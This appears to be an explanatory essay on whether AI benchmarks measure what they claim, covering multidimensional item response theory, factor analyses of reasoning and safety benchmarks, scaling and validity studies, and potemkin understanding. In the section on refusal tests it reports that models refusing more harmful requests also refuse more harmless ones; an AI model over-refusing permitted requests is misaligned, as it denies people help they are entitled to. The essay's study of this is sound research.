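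Multidimensional item response theory gives each language model several abilities instead of one, and gives each item a separate discrimination for each ability. In the version that *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets beside the ordinary two-parameter model, the chance that model $i$ gets item $j$ right is

$$P_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_{j1}\theta_{i1}+a_{j2}\theta_{i2}+\dots+a_{jD}\theta_{iD}-b_j\big),$$

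where $D$ is the number of abilities and a higher $b_j$ still means a harder item.

A hypothetical test has 100 items, all with a $b$ of 0. Half depend only on reasoning, with discriminations of 1.5 for reasoning and 0 for knowledge, and the other half depend only on knowledge.

| Model | Reasoning ability | Knowledge ability | Reasoning items right | Knowledge items right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
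| A | 1 | −1 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Rasch model, which uses only the raw score, would assign all three the same ability. If the test had 80 reasoning items and 20 knowledge items, A would score 69% and B 31%, so the designers' choice of items determines which model looks better. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, a textbook chapter, warns that assuming a single ability can distort conclusions, especially about growth. If A's developer released a new version with B's profile, accuracy would stay at 50% despite a large loss in one ability and a large gain in the other.

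The abilities can be separated only if some items weight them differently from others. If every item had a discrimination of 1 for both, only the sum of the two abilities would matter, and A, B and C would each have a 50% chance of getting each item right. The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. This isn't always realistic, because a model that can't follow a question won't answer it reliably, however much it knows about the subject.

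### Two factors behind 16 benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies this approach to the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions. The questions come from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety, but the researchers didn't tell the software which were which. The software found two main factors, or abilities inferred statistically from the answers, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly each factor correlates with the scores on five of the benchmarks.

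| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning and knowledge | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Not relying on social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking or withholding dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

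The direction of a factor is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of an ability and of all its discriminations leaves every predicted chance the same. On the safety factor, low values apparently correspond to safer behaviour, so the minus signs in that column don't mean that safer models failed the safety tests. The negative figure for WMDP under general reasoning is meaningful, because models that reason well tend to know more about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and showing that knowledge lowers their WMDP score.

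A single benchmark can also mix different kinds of items. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 250 are harmless requests that a model should answer. Success on those correlated more with general reasoning, while success on the harmful prompts correlated with safety. HarmBench's copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, correlated much less with the safety factor than its other items did.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers the researchers had held back, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each model would do as well on every question as on the whole benchmark. But plain average scores were slightly better for ranking models on randomly chosen new questions. Extra factors therefore help explain individual answers more than they help rank models.

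Because BBQ's own items helped define the factors, its correlation of 0.85 may be inflated. Ai2 also points out that all the models were released by March 2025 and that the factors depend on the benchmarks included. Six of those benchmarks tested reasoning and ten tested safety, so it isn't surprising that reasoning and safety were the top factors.

### How a reasoning test can pass for a bias test

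In a typical BBQ item, the model is given a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to answer who is strong. The options are "John", "Maria" and "not answerable". The last is correct because nothing in the passage settles the question. A model might answer "John" because it relies on a stereotype or just because it reasons badly.

The opposite error is also possible. A model that has learned the stereotype could recognise a trick question from the lack of evidence in the passage and answer correctly. It would look unbiased on BBQ but might still favour men when asked to write about an athlete or choose between job applicants, where nothing signals a trick.

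Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested BBQ in another way, by comparing its ranking of 53 models with the rankings from other benchmarks. On average, the correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

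A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with bias tests. It gives models details about a person, such as age, education, race and gender, has them predict whether that person earns more than $50,000, and compares the predictions across groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and get a worse score.

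The bias benchmarks' correlations with one another were often close to zero or negative, so even a good test of bias might correlate weakly with the rest. This makes these comparisons less convincing. For BBQ, the evidence is stronger when the correlations are combined with a reading of the items, which shows why reasoning would help in answering them.

### Whether tests with the same name agree

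Desai and colleagues also examined whether 48 benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after, having excluded eight others with formatting problems or scores too close together. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their rankings should agree less with those from tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

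Benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge met the first condition but not the second. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers also checked individual answers by fitting either one shared ability to a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability to each. Separate abilities raised the AUROC for predicting withheld answers by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks.

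Reasoning and knowledge could be separate abilities in a language model even if scores on the two rise together. Among children aged 5 to 15, taller children tend to know more words because they tend to be older. The open models in this sample ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and the larger ones probably reason better and know more. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Their results do show that a model's rank on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence about its reasoning in particular.

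Tests of refusal and over-refusal gave the opposite result. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and modeling the two tests with separate abilities improved the AUROC by 0.062, the largest gain for any pairing. This gain may overstate the case for two abilities, because the statistical model required success on every item to rise with ability. It therefore could not represent a single tendency to refuse that raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. Such a tendency would resemble the response criterion in true/false tests.

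Benchmarks may also rank models similarly because they share a format. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests marked by a model judge. Among bias benchmarks, the gender and race versions of one test agreed more closely than two different tests of gender bias. A factor that looks like an ability could therefore partly reflect how the benchmarks collect and mark answers.

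### How much of the common factor is model size?

Kearns tried to separate abilities from model size, using 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. He started from the shortcomings of two existing methods. Latent factor models, which psychologists use, allow for errors specific to each task but ignore model size. Observational scaling laws, which computer scientists use, relate abilities to size or training computation, but they extract the abilities with principal component analysis, which does not allow for task-specific errors. As a result, a model's trouble with one task's answer format can count as a lack of ability.

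His "structured capabilities model" combines the two. For a language model with $n$ parameters,

$$x=Lf+e,\qquad f=w\log n+\varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ contains the model's task scores, adjusted for guessing and then converted to log-odds. The vector $f$ contains the model's abilities, $L$ gives the weight of each ability in each task, and $e$ contains the errors specific to each task. The second equation lets abilities grow with model size at rates $w$, and $\varepsilon$ lets models of the same size differ in ability.

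An ordinary factor model of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The language models' size explained about 47% of the differences between them on this factor. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor, and suggests the same explanation for the "Artificial General Ability" that Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024.

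But his own results show that the dominant factor broke up because he converted the scores to log-odds, not because he included size. When he made the conversion but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. A factor linked with size could also still be an ability, since larger models may be better at reasoning.

Including size improved the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh fit against complexity, but worsened the measures of absolute fit, such as the root-mean-square error of approximation (0.068 with size and 0.062 without, where lower is better).

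Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new task. He left out one task at a time, related it to the abilities using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, "Temporal sequences", accounts for about 70% of the gap between their averages. Without that task, the average errors would be 0.89 and 0.99.

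The thesis makes a reasonable case for including both size and measurement error, and it clearly shows that abilities estimated from other tasks predict better than size does. It doesn't show that the new model predicts better than observational scaling laws.

### Why a factor has no name of its own

Kearns interprets his largest factor as covering simple counting and parsing, the second as semantic intuition and some reasoning, and the third as keeping track of several steps. The software produced only numbers, and Kearns wrote these labels to describe the tasks that each factor helped to explain.

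The mathematics doesn't even fix which abilities to name. Rotating the axes of the ability space, with a matrix $R$, changes every ability and discrimination but none of the predictions:

$$(Ra)^\top(R\theta)=a^\top\theta.$$

In the earlier example, model A had a reasoning ability of 1 and a knowledge ability of −1. Another analyst could describe A by an overall level of 0 and a lean towards reasoning of 1.41. Reasoning items would then have a discrimination of 1.06 on each of these dimensions, and A's predicted chance of answering them correctly would still be σ(1.06 × 0 + 1.06 × 1.41), or 82%. Because the two descriptions give the same predictions, no set of answers could show whether the underlying factors are reasoning and knowledge or general ability and a style of thinking. Software usually follows a convention of choosing axes that make each item depend mainly on one factor.

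Ai2 found the same two factors each time it repeated its analysis, which is good evidence that the pattern is stable but weaker evidence that the factors' names are accurate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three factors in 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks and called them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but it says these names were "eyeballed" from the pattern of results.

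Researchers can also use the names to decide in advance which items belong together, then test that grouping against the data. This is confirmatory analysis, whereas the searches described so far are exploratory. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that exploratory factors are produced by the analysis, so they can't serve as a hypothesis that the data might reject. It therefore tests a grouping that MMLU's designers had fixed. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) does something similar for HarmBench, using one statistical model that groups items as standard, contextual or copyright requests and another that groups them by seven kinds of harm.

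A confirmatory model can fail to fit the data, so a good fit is evidence for how the items are grouped, but not for what the groups are named. If all the knowledge items were multiple-choice and all the reasoning items required written answers, the data could support two groups even if the difference between them came from format. Researchers need evidence from outside the answers to justify naming the groups "knowledge" and "reasoning".

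### Tests made for people

For many benchmarks, the outside evidence comes from human test-takers. Examiners know from long experience what passing a law or medical exam implies about a person, and developers rely on that knowledge when they report that a model has passed. This is reasonable only if passing implies something similar about a model.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, checked whether models and students find the same questions hard. They gave 18 open-weight models 1,053 multiple-choice questions on reading, US history and economics, and compared the probability the models assigned to the correct answer with the share of students who chose it. The highest correlations, from 0.32 to 0.56, were on reading questions for intermediate learners of English. On some history questions for fourth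 graders, models were more confident about the ones that students found harder. Larger models weren't clearly more humanlike in this respect, even after the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to match the students' answers as closely as possible.

Later results are somewhat more favourable. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can partly reproduce the questions' order of difficulty, but find them too easy overall and vary too little. It cites a test of ten models on 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, in which the models underestimated the difficulty.

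A student who scores 70% on a history exam has usually answered most of the easy questions, so a teacher can assume that the student knows the basics. This inference is weaker for a model if the order of difficulty is different for it, because it may have missed questions that nearly every student gets right. The exam can still be useful, since the model's right answers can still come from knowing history.

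Surveys allow a closer comparison, because researchers can check whether answers to the same groups of questions are correlated in both people and models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did this for 37 models on workplace questionnaires. On a scale of work engagement, the similarity between the human and model factors averaged 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.76 expected by chance, and ten of the models did no better than chance. A standard check for whether two parts of a questionnaire measure different things also failed for 67% of pairs in the models' answers, compared with 33% in people's. For questions about work performance, the models' answers did follow the human grouping.

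Personality questionnaires have similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in people's answers, even where the usual measure of consistency was acceptable. These questionnaires have no right answers, so the results don't carry over directly to law or medical exams, but they show that we can't assume that factors found in people also exist in models.

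### Do models misunderstand as people do?

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue against using human exams to test language models. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask. They say it works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get many different haiku questions wrong, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

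To state this formally, let an interpretation $f$ label every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains all the interpretations that people hold. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

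A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. The same holds for language models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. If they don't, a model can answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, taking a correct definition as the sign that a model understood a concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they often failed to use the concepts they had defined. They made errors 40% of the time when writing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. When classifying examples, they got about 28% wrong. The reported rate was 55% because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would count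 as 100%.

One objection is that a correct definition is too little evidence of understanding. A teacher might also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore required correct classifications as well, and found that this improved performance on further questions only modestly.

Their answer to the objection that people might fail too is weaker. They give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. In the everyday reasoning tests in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and models could both work out when soup would get warmer, but both made mistakes about soup cooling on a table. Changing a single word often led both groups to make similar mistakes. Those tests didn't involve defining concepts, but they suggest that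 human understanding is less consistent than the keystone argument assumes.

The formal definition also leaves no room for slips. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues see this as a combination of answers that no human would give. But recognising the failure is some evidence that GPT-4o had the concept and lacked the skill to write the lines, much as a person can know what a sonnet is and write a bad one.

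A model can also be marked wrong on something it understands. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions from which the researchers had removed something essential. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted one of these definitions while supplying the missing condition in its own reasoning, so it knew the term but had failed to read the definition literally.

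The seven models in the potemkin study are now old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but its argument doesn't depend on those rates. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that an exam score predicts performance on more questions of the same kind. The score can't establish whether the model can do other things that a person with that score could do.

### Evidence from real tasks

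The most direct check is to compare exam scores with performance on the work itself. Bean and colleagues use "predictive validity" to mean how well a test forecasts later performance. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that medical benchmarks need such checks because they consist largely of licensing-exam questions. Its proof-of-concept experiments with real clinical data found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

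A strong correlation with clinical work wouldn't be enough to justify the name "medical knowledge". Suppose that, across many models, a medical exam correlates 0.80 with performance on hospital records. A general reasoning test correlates 0.85 with the same performance and 0.90 with the exam. The correlation between exam and clinical performance among models with equal reasoning scores is then

$$\frac{0.80-0.90\times0.85}{\sqrt{(1-0.90^2)(1-0.85^2)}}\approx0.15.$$

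The exam would still help a hospital choose between models, but mostly because it measures general reasoning. To assess medical knowledge specifically, the hospital would need a test that still predicted clinical performance after adjusting for general reasoning.

The choice of real task matters too. Kearns cites a 2025 study led by Andrew Bean, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. An exam question usually includes a complete description of the case, whereas a patient may leave out an important symptom or misread the advice. A benchmark could therefore measure medical knowledge well but poorly predict how much a model helps the people who consult it.
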